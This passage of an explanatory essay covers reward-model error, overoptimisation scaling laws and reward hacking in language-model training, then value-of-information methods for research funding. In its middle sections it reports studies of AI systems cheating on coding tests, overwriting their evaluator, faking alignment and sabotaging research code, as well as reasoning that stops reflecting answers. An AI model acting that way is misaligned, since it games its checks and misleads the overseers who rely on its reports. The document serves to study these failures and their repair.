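Results on Atari were mixed. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on the program's comparisons never caught up with those trained on the true score. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm. An agent that drives at random seldom overtakes another car and so seldom scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

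The researchers also had to keep updating the reward model during training, because a model that is accurate for the first policy may be inaccurate for the policy it helps to produce. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

### How the gap grows with optimisation

Human judgements are too expensive for measuring this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score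 first rose and then fell, an effect known as overoptimisation.

They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. Let *d* be the square root of this divergence. When the agent samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold score is approximately:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

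For reinforcement learning, the best fit was:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and the second at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

These curves show what happens with a proxy, and the substitution gap also requires the gain from optimising the gold reward itself. Suppose that this gain is *ad*, for some constant *a*. For selection among samples, the gap is then:

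*ad* − *d*(α − β*d*) = (*a* − α)*d* + β*d*²

For example, let *a* = 1.2, α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Distance *d* | Gain with gold reward | Gain with proxy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The proxy is the same in every row, but the gap grows fifteenfold. A developer who stops at the proxy's peak, *d* = 2.5, avoids the decline but still gives up whatever the gold reward could have gained from further optimisation.

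Gao and colleagues attribute the linear part of the shortfall to noise in the proxy, which gives some answers high scores by luck. They attribute the part that contains β mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Retraining the proxy on fresh answers should also help. If a reinforcement learning run covers the distance in *k* equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and α and β stay the same, the formula predicts a gold score higher by β*d* log *k*. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it.

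Changing the policy had less effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimising against the same proxy, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result about the penalty may depend on the training settings.

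Overoptimization also occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits their curves too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

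√min(log *M*, *K*)

Allowing the policy to move further therefore helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*, after which the amount of data limits further improvement. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score closely followed √(log *M*), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. The fitted curve has a constant term, so the gold score need not rise by the same percentage. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, but have not yet tested it by training policies.

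More capable optimisers may need much better rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with a fixed, imperfect objective produces valuable outcomes if its capabilities are limited by the right amount and catastrophic ones if it is extremely capable. An objective that is safe for an extremely capable agent would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what its designers want.

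### Random errors and exploitable errors

The effect of a judge's errors on training depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers in training. Suppose that a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *f* and rejects a right one with probability *m*, regardless of anything else about the answer. A right answer then earns 1 − *m* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so the difference is:

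1 − *m* − *f*

With 40% of verdicts reversed, the difference is 0.2 instead of 1. This weaker signal still favours correct answers on average, and training averages it over many attempts. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, despite training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%, so the substitution gap was only 3.8 percentage points.

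Selection tolerates random errors much less well than training does. In Hou's experiment, reversing 30% of a perfect judge's verdicts lowered the success rate by 48 points. The models and problems differed, but the contrast shows why a gap measured at run time is a poor estimate of the gap in training.

Tolerance of reward errors has limits. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. In other experiments, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, although an unusual training setup may explain part of the drop.

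Errors that the policy can exploit are far more harmful. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi describe, trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because correct answers earned a higher average reward.

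Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with an oracle on some training steps. When they used the oracle on one step in ten, the policy plateaued only temporarily instead of permanently. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

Whether a policy finds such an error can depend on chance. In another experiment, a judge sometimes accepted empty answers, and five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. A single pair of training runs could therefore show either a large gap or almost none.

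### Accurate rewards can slow training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify low reward variance as a problem that even a perfectly accurate reward can have. They define accuracy as the share of pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly. Reward variance measures how much the rewards differ among the answers the current policy is likely to give.

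Suppose that an answer can be poor, fair or excellent. Reward X gives these answers 0, 0.01 and 1, and reward Y gives them 0, 1 and 1. X ranks every pair correctly, but Y doesn't distinguish fair from excellent. If a policy gives poor and fair answers equally often and almost never an excellent one, the variance of the reward is 0.000025 under X and 0.25 under Y, so a simple training algorithm would learn to avoid poor answers much faster with Y. Once the policy gives only fair and excellent answers, X has a high variance and Y has none. The better reward therefore depends on the policy's current ability.

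Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold fall in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove that, in a simplified model, training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate reward can work because it gives one good answer a very high score, and its ranking of the rest hardly matters. GRPO would remove some of the disadvantage of a low-variance reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

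In their main experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward for training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They compared it with five reward models trained on its labels, and with an altered version that kept its ranking but separated the answers less. All the rewards were on the same scale:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
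| Learned from other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, less separation | 0.111 | 100% |

The reward that ranked outputs correctly but gave them similar scores raised the true score more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward raised the true score more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under the learned reward and could start to fall. The substitution gap was therefore negative at first and would become positive if training continued long enough.

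Variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, one model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true score the most. The best reward model also differed between policies.

### Can perfect information hurt?

Perfect information can't harm an ideal user. Christiano and colleagues and Razin and colleagues both found that some agents did worse with the true reward than with an imperfect copy, which seems to contradict this principle.

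In both experiments, however, the copy was trained on labels generated from the true reward. (The human comparisons in Enduro are an exception, because people added their own knowledge.) Anyone with the true reward could have generated the same labels, trained the same reward model and used it. An ideal user would therefore have done at least as well with the true reward as with the copy. The loss came from the implementation, which fed the true reward directly to a particular algorithm.

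A learning algorithm falls short of an ideal user partly because it follows a fixed rule. GRPO increases the probability of an attempt according to its advantage and has no mechanism for identifying a misleading reward or a small but important difference between two rewards.

The reward also affects exploration. Suppose a task has two steps, and an untrained policy gets each one right 1% of the time. If the true reward is given only for completing the task, the policy receives it once in 10,000 attempts, and there is a 90% chance that it receives nothing in its first 1,000. A cruder reward that also rewards the first step gives the policy something to learn from in about 1 of every 100 attempts. The cruder reward may eventually cause trouble, for example if the policy learns to repeat the first step for more reward, but until then the policy learns faster.

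Perfect information can make a fixed algorithm perform worse, but it cannot leave a developer worse off if they can choose how to use it. A negative substitution gap in training is a reason to try reshaping the true reward or changing the algorithm, but it does not show that knowing the true reward is worthless.

### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about the task. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and several kinds of reward. It solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training, and these were its gains:

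| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The correct reward seems to add 29.1 points compared with the untrained model, but it adds only 7.7 points compared with a random reward. Researchers who omit the second comparison would attribute gains from the rest of the training process to the reward.

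Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right more often than the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code more than 90% of the time. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which alone raised its score by 15 points. In decision analysis, these 15 points are a value of implementation, because the model could already solve the problems and only needed to use its better method.

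The result did not hold for most other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little with random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Making them write Python also generally lowered their scores. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a maths competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

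Researchers still disagree about how a random reward can help. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a limit on how much one update may change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). If the limit is 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. This may favour behaviours that are already common, which could explain how random rewards push the policy in a particular direction even though the average advantage in GRPO is zero. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

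In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the improvement. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that a strong model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards harm it less and improvement is more likely.

The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards leads the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

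Memorisation can't explain all the gains, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated problems. They trained two versions of OLMo on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from shortly after the developers switched to more selective data. When the earlier version produced the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version produced them, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later version gained 13.7. Since the rewarded answers were identical, the number of lucky wrong answers can't account for the difference between the two versions.

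The averages are more informative than the best runs. One run raised the later version from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in that group of 16 runs was 4.5 points. A developer would need correct answers to identify the best run, so choosing it uses the information that the random reward left out.

These findings matter for the literature on training with imperfect rewards because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A small gap between the results of training with correct and faulty rewards in those studies may reflect what Qwen models had already learned, and may not hold for other models.

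### Correct rewards and wrong goals

A policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gives the classic demonstration. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin at the far end of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still run and jump well, but it had learned to reach the end instead of the coin.

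In the training levels, going to the coin and going to the end always earned the same reward, so even perfect scoring could not distinguish the two goals. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure much rarer, because the same reward then gave more information about which goal the agent was pursuing.

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a plan for proving when learned rewards are accurate enough to use, also acknowledges that such work does not help with inner alignment, which may be a bigger problem than specifying the right reward.

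*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found a related gap between correct answers and sound reasoning in language models rewarded only for their final answers. One of its measures, causal importance, is how much the written reasoning affects the answer. On some tasks, training made the reasoning worse by such measures. But on the hardest problems in a maths collection, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Reasoning was more likely to improve where training produced large gains in performance, perhaps because a model can't solve hard problems without using its reasoning.

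This matters when people rely on a model's reasoning to monitor it. A perfect reward for answers is still imperfect for reasoning, so a training experiment can show no gap in accuracy while leaving a serious fault in how the policy reaches its answers. The OLMo version that reached only 8.5% with a correct reward had a different problem. It failed to learn the task, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing another goal.

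### Repairing the reward or changing what the policy learns

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. Developers can address it by correcting the reward or by changing what the policy learns from a faulty one. Anthropic compared these approaches in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025).

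The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it appears to have passed. They then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never encouraged. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code.

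Preventing the cheating prevented this wider misbehaviour. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. This left the reward unchanged, and the model still learned to cheat. A plausible reason the cheating did not spread into other misbehaviour is that a model which cheats with permission does not learn to act against its instructions.

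Ordinary safety training worked less well. After training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when working as an agent. More varied safety training was effective.

Which repair looks better depends on what *J* measures. If it measures how many coding tasks the model really solves, correcting the reward works better, because a model trained with the inoculation prompt still learns to cheat. If *J* measures sabotage, both repairs help. The gap between the faulty reward and a perfect one would then overstate the need for a better judge, since changing the prompt can bring much of the same benefit.

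Correcting a reward can be cheap when the loopholes are easy to find. One automated process in Gupta and Joshi's survey repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60. Learned judges are harder to secure. Researchers trained one judge to reject the meaningless answers that had fooled it, which reduced false acceptances during training from an average of 655 per run to 42. A new search still found answers that fooled judges hardened this way between 9% and 31% of the time.

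Fixing the policy can leave much of the problem unsolved. In one experiment, a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code, and it learned to do so in 99.9% of attempts. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied the cheating, and during training they reduced the advantage of attempts in which the pattern was strong. Cheating fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems the model actually solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. This worked much better than suppressing the pattern only when the trained model produced its answers, which lowered cheating to 72.3%.

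The policy's earlier training also affects whether it discovers a loophole. In another experiment, six models first learned from another model's worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Selecting the examples by true reward removed this inherited cheating, even though the later training still had the loophole.

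## From a measured gap to a research priority

Suppose a developer finds that a perfect judge would raise an agent's success rate by 28 percentage points, and decides to spend the next year improving the judge. That decision assumes four things:

- Replacing the judge caused the gain.
- Research can close a useful part of the gap.
- The gain is worth its cost.
- The gain will survive improvements to the policy.

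Oracle substitution is good evidence that the judge caused the gain, but much weaker evidence of what research can achieve, what it will cost or how long the benefit will last.

### From the gap to the decision

Even the causal claim can fail if the oracle does more than judge, as the simulator did when it reported which step of a plan had hit a wall. In training, part of the gain may come from the training process itself, as in the experiments with random rewards by Shao and colleagues. Developers can address both problems by restricting the oracle to the kind of output the real judge gives and also testing an uninformative judge. The causal claim then holds, but only for that policy, those tasks and that number of candidates.

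A large gap can also be a reason not to work on the judge. If many capable people have tried to improve judges and most of the gap remains, the rest is probably hard to close. But a large gap may only reflect neglect if few people have tried, and recent progress helps distinguish these cases. Kwok and colleagues improved a judge's rankings just by changing how they obtained its scores, which suggests that developers had overlooked some easy improvements.

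Researchers can find out what a partial improvement would be worth by making the oracle worse, as Hou did by reversing some of its verdicts. That value depends on the agent. In the model of selecting from several candidates, the success rate rises in proportion to *q*, the judge's chance of finding a right candidate when there is one, so half the improvement in *q* brings half the gain. In the two-answer example, improving a judge from 50% to 60% accuracy gains nothing, because an ideal user would ignore both versions. Neither calculation shows how likely a team is to achieve the improvement, so someone has to forecast that separately.

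The gap also leaves out costs and other ways of getting the same gain. In the model, with *p* (each candidate's chance of being right) at 0.3 and *q* at 0.4, sampling sixteen candidates instead of four would raise the success rate from 48.4% to 57.9% without any research. Sometimes the alternative is free, as it was for MiniMax-M2.1, where switching off the critic would have closed most of the gap. But a better judge is largely a one-off expense, while extra candidates cost money on every task, so which is cheaper depends on how many tasks the agent will attempt.

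Finally, policies improve quickly, often because another company releases a better model, so a gain measured with today's policy may not last. Raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.184 to the success rate when *p* is 0.3 and 0.188 when *p* is 0.4, but only 0.079 when *p* is 0.8. Stronger policies also tend to make errors that are harder to catch, so *q* might not stay at 0.8. Developers can check this by testing a new judge on candidates from the strongest policy available. Work on the policy has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because if next year's model will raise *p* anyway, a project that raises *p* now helps for only a year.

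### The agent's gain and the manager's gain

Now suppose that a research manager can fund only one of two projects for this agent. The projects cost the same, their outcomes are independent, and a failed project gains nothing. With hypothetical chances of success, the choice looks like this:

| | Work on the judge | Work on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Result of success | *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.4 |
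| Gain from success | 0.184 | 0.104 |
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected gain | 0.092 | 0.083 |

Without more information, the manager should fund work on the judge, even though the policy has the larger substitution gap (0.516, against 0.276 for the judge). Success on the judge would close two-thirds of its gap, while success on the policy would close only a fifth.

A manager who knew in advance which projects would work could do better:

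- With probability 0.5, work on the judge would succeed. The manager funds it and gains 0.184.
- With probability 0.4, work on the judge would fail and work on the policy would succeed. The manager funds the policy and gains 0.104.
- With probability 0.1, both would fail, and the manager gains nothing.

The average gain is 0.134, so the manager's EVPI is 0.134 − 0.092 = 0.042. This is less than a sixth of the judge's gap of 0.276, although both are gains from perfect information. A perfect judge would show the agent which of its four candidates are right, whereas perfect information would only show the manager which of two projects is better, and neither project would produce a perfect judge. A manager who treated 0.276 as the value of investigating which project to choose would be willing to spend far too much on it.

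Most of the manager's uncertainty that matters concerns the judge:

| What the manager learns | Value |
|---|---|
| Whether each project would work | 0.042 |
| Only whether work on the judge would succeed | 0.042 |
| Only whether work on the policy would succeed | 0.010 |
| The result of a pilot that predicts the judge project's outcome with 80% accuracy | 0.023 |

Knowing whether the judge project would succeed is as useful as knowing the outcomes of both projects. If it would succeed, the manager funds it regardless of the policy project, and if it would fail, only the policy project is worth trying. Knowing whether the policy project would succeed is less useful, because the manager would switch to it if success were certain but would then gain only 0.104 instead of an expected 0.092.

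The pilot is an imperfect study, so its value is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). When it predicts success, work on the judge has an 80% chance of succeeding and an expected gain of 0.147, so the manager funds it. When it predicts failure, that expected gain drops to 0.037, and the manager instead funds work on the policy, which has an expected gain of 0.083. The two predictions are equally likely, so the expected gain with the pilot is 0.115. This is 0.023 more than without the pilot, and that difference is the EVSI. A pilot with an accuracy below about 55% would have no value, because work on the judge would have the higher expected gain even after a prediction of failure.

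The ranking of the projects is fragile. If the judge project's chance of success is 45% instead of 50%, work on the policy becomes slightly better, and few people can forecast research that precisely. The EVPI is steadier, staying between 0.033 and 0.046 for any chance between 40% and 60%. A manager who can't tell which project is better may therefore still be able to estimate the value of finding out. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) deals with problems like this, in which a decision-maker has a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single set.

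### Subtracting the cost of a study

To compare these values with a budget, the manager has to multiply them by the number of tasks affected and the value of each success. Suppose the agent will attempt 200,000 tasks over two years, and each additional success is worth $5. Perfect information about the two projects is worth about $42,000, and the pilot about $23,000. If the pilot costs $10,000, its expected net benefit of sampling, which is the EVSI for all affected tasks minus the total cost of the study, is about $13,000.

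Delay can cancel the benefit of a pilot. Suppose the manager waits six months for the pilot's result before funding either project, so the improvement reaches only 150,000 tasks. The expected number of additional successes is then about 17,300, compared with 18,400 if the manager funds work on the judge immediately. Waiting for the pilot would therefore reduce the expected benefit even if the pilot were free. With a two-year horizon, the pilot has to finish within about five months to have any value. An agent that its developers will soon replace justifies less preliminary study than one they expect to use for a decade.

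### How health researchers set priorities

Health economists have developed this method furthest. ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, set up a task force to make it easier to use, and the group's first report was *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020). It recommends working through the following steps:

1. Build a model of the decision and give every uncertain quantity a probability distribution. Leaving out a quantity because nobody has data on it amounts to treating it as certain.
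2. Calculate the EVPI per patient and multiply it by the number of patients the decision will affect. If the result is less than the cost of research, stop.
3. Calculate the EVPPI for groups of quantities that one study could measure together.
4. Calculate the EVSI for particular study designs, subtract their costs, and choose the design with the largest expected net benefit of sampling.

Research is shown to be worthwhile by a positive net benefit of sampling, which subtracts the costs of a study, including any loss to participants who receive the worse treatment during it, from the value of the information it is expected to provide. An EVPI above the cost of research is not enough, because no real study provides perfect information.

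In the task force's worked example, perfect information about three treatments is worth two years of healthy life per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, the total is 943 years after discounting future benefits. If a year of healthy life is valued at $50,000, research costing more than $47 million can't be worthwhile.

A small benefit per person can be important when many people are affected. *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests* estimated that perfect information about whether to use NephroCheck, a test for acute kidney injury, was worth £11.62 per patient, or about £66 million for all patients over ten years. Learning exactly how well early treatment prevents the injury was worth £5.05 million. Better measurements of patients' quality of life were worth nothing because they would not have changed the decision.

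The totals depend heavily on how long the decision will matter. Fenwick and colleagues' task force found that published studies tend to report results for one year and then for ten to twenty years, with no clear justification. They recommend explaining the choice of time horizon and trying several others. The number of tasks an AI agent will attempt is at least as hard to predict, since it depends on when a better agent replaces the current one.

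The method can also show when to stop studying a question and act. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (Gkekas, Parker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ways of recruiting and keeping participants in clinical trials. They calculate that telephone reminders would bring in about 342 more participants per 1,000 and that further research on reminders is worth nothing. But adopting a revised information leaflet would lose about 20 participants per 1,000, while further research on it is worth about 11.

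However, the value of zero for reminders partly results from the method. Gkekas and colleagues considered only effects within the 95% confidence interval, and for reminders the whole interval showed a benefit. Their simulation therefore could not produce a case where reminders fail, although the evidence came from only two studies. They also recommend more research on any strategy where the value of that research exceeds the median for strategies of the same kind. This rule always selects about half of the strategies, even if research on all of them is worth very little, though they intend it as one of six criteria.

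### What reviewers did with the numbers

A value estimate is useful only if it affects what someone funds. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tested this at SWOG, a large US network that runs cancer trials. They estimated the value of nine proposed trials, using data from the proposals and published research. They asked experts or used historical data to describe how uncertain each treatment's effect was, and the lead investigators then reviewed the inputs. Members of SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, before and after seeing the estimates.

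The average score changed for eight of the nine proposals, getting worse for seven of them, but no recommendation switched between approval and rejection. The estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.4 billion, and neither their sign nor their size was detectably associated with the changes in score. The proposal with the highest estimate started with the worst score, 4.00, and stayed there. No comparison group scored the proposals twice without seeing any estimates, so some scores might have changed anyway.

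The committee may have had good reasons to discount the figures. In a survey at the end, 87% of respondents rated feasibility as very or extremely important, compared with 27% for the estimated value of the research. Feasibility matters because even a valuable trial is a poor investment if it can't recruit patients. Some investigators also complained that the estimates put them at a disadvantage for testing expensive drugs. Of all respondents, 42% supported adding the estimates to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

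The method has also seen limited use elsewhere. According to the ISPOR task force, people regard it as complex, slow to compute and hard to interpret, and think it misses important uncertainties. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015) adds that the values have no upper limit, so it is hard to tell whether a given figure is large. Many analysts also stop before the most useful step, which is to estimate whether a particular piece of research would be worth its cost. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review, found no study that reported an EVSI or an expected net benefit of sampling, so the studies it covered could only show which facts might be worth learning.

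### The value of improving a model

Most of these analyses estimate the value of information about a treatment. Improving a judge is more like improving the model that a decision-maker uses to compare treatments. *When is a model good enough?* (Strong and Oakley, 2014) proposes measuring the expected value of model improvement. *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models* (Strong, 2012) describes the method in detail.

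For each part of the model that may be wrong, the analyst adds a correction called a discrepancy, which is the difference between that part's output and the true value. Since its size is unknown, the analyst gives it a probability distribution and calculates the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for it. The EVPPI is an upper bound on the value of a better model, because a more realistic model usually needs new inputs that are themselves uncertain.

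Strong applied the method to a model that compares one drug with two for treating HIV. The model moves patients between four states, from relatively healthy to dead, with fixed yearly probabilities. He considered three ways in which it might be wrong:

| Possible flaw | Value of learning the correction, per patient | Share of the total EVPI |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of death changes over time | £7.86 | 2% |
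| The second drug's benefit fades | £110.21 | 33% |
| Patients' earlier health affects their later health | £699.06 | 73% |

Building a more complex model to capture the changing risk of death would therefore not be worthwhile, but the other two flaws might be worth fixing. The results depend on Strong's judgement of how large each error could be, and he deliberately allowed a wide range of errors for the effect of earlier health. They also depend on how close the decision is. He valued a year of life at £12,000 because that made the choice between the treatments close. At £30,000, using two drugs was so clearly better that learning any of the corrections was worth almost nothing.

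A judge's discrepancy is the difference between a candidate's score and its true quality. Learning it exactly would make the judge perfect, so the value of learning it is the judge's substitution gap if the agent makes the best use of the scores it receives. Strong's method also lets researchers divide the judge into parts. For example, the checklist judge that Raghavendra and colleagues tested can fail because the checklist omits a requirement or because the model that marks the patches misreads one. Researchers could correct the checklists alone, the marking alone, and then both, and see which correction recovers the most bugs.

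The bound applies when the judge selects from fixed candidates. If the judge also supplies reward in training, the candidates change and the gain can exceed the bound. The bound can also be too low if the analyst underestimates how wrong the model might be, and Strong and Oakley describe the interpretation as loose. Strong suggests erring on the side of more uncertainty. If the value is still small, the existing model is probably good enough. Developers can use this to rule out work on parts of a judge that seem faulty but hardly affect what the agent selects.

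### How AI safety funders choose

AI safety funders seem to rely mainly on judgement. None appears to have published a value-of-information calculation for dividing money between work on reward models and work on policies.

Researchers have also tried to calculate priorities more broadly. *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes his colleague Max Dalton's mathematical model of how additional money and people lead to progress on a safety problem. The model worked best for technical research, where feedback is clearer, and less well for research on strategy. The interview does not give the model's inputs or results, but it discusses two major uncertainties. If very general AI is five years away, researchers should perhaps concentrate on the most essential work, such as making systems more transparent, while with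 thirty years they could do more theory. If future systems use a different architecture, years of work on making neural networks safe could be wasted.

Some published figures are much less useful. The web page *Expected Value of AI Safety Research* estimates that finding out how difficult alignment is would be worth between $1 billion and $10 billion. Its table of estimates doesn't list the probabilities or payoffs behind that range, so the range offers no basis for choosing a project.

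Large grant programmes are open about their use of judgement. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, lists 21 areas of technical research it wants to support. It says the list favours areas its grant evaluators know well and isn't meant to show the most important ones. *Grantmaking*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a programme that considered only researchers whom experts had nominated, because it had limited capacity to evaluate applications. In both cases, the evaluators' time and knowledge limited what the funder could compare, and a full decision model for each proposal would need more of both.

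Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes a more basic difficulty. For many goals in AI governance, the funder is unsure whether it can achieve them and whether achieving them would be good or bad. It calls the second problem "sign uncertainty". The two-project example assumes that a higher success rate is always better. If there were a 25% chance that a more capable policy would do as much harm as the manager expected it to do good, the expected gain from the policy project would fall by half, from 0.083 to 0.042. The measured gap doesn't reflect this risk, because it depends only on how well the agent does the tasks in the test.

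### Judgement, calculation and portfolios

The best argument for judgement is that a calculation depends on the quality of its forecasts. An experienced researcher may know that a team is weak or that a similar idea failed elsewhere, but may find it hard to express this as a probability. The ISPOR task force also acknowledges that no analysis can include possibilities that nobody has thought of. Calculation also takes time. If perfect information about a choice is worth $42,000, a few months of a senior researcher's work on the analysis could cost more than that.

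But even a rough calculation can show which guess matters. In the two-project example, a manager with time to investigate only one project should choose the judge project, because learning its outcome is worth four times as much as learning the policy project's. People who rank the projects by intuition may never notice this, and may disagree without knowing whether they differ on the size of the gain or the chance of achieving it.

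Structured scoring is a compromise. In the CHNRI method, developed for child health, experts score many research ideas against a set of criteria, and the organisers combine the scores. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* reports that the World Health Organization presented results from five such exercises to 40 representatives of funding organisations in 2009, partly to find out whether attractiveness to funders should be another criterion. AI developers could similarly ask experts to score how likely a project is to succeed, how much of the gap it would close and whether the gain would last. The scores would make the forecasts explicit without a full model, although the experts could share mistaken assumptions.

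Funders can also split the budget between the two projects. An equal split has a higher expected gain than funding the judge project alone if half the budget gives each project more than about 52% of its original chance of success. If it gives each project 70%, the expected gain is 0.124, compared with 0.092 for funding the judge project alone and 0.115 for choosing after the 80%-accurate pilot. The advantage comes from diminishing returns, so the manager doesn't have to be risk-averse to prefer splitting. Early results from both projects would also help the manager decide which one to expand.

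A diversified portfolio still requires judgement about what would make projects fail. Five judges that all depend on the same language model may share its blind spots, so funding all five provides less protection than funding five independent ones. Small grants are also a poor choice for work that needs a minimum scale, since two projects that can't succeed with half the budget will both fail if the money is split between them.

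## Deciding where human labels and reviews go

After choosing a project, developers still have to decide what people should label, answer or review. Each item takes some of a person's time and gives information that may be wrong. Its value is therefore an expected value of sample information (EVSI), calculated for one item at a time.

### The value of a question

Suppose an agent is tidying a customer's database and can ask the customer one question:

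- Should the tables be in order of date or of name? Both answers are equally likely, and the right order is worth 1 more than the wrong one.
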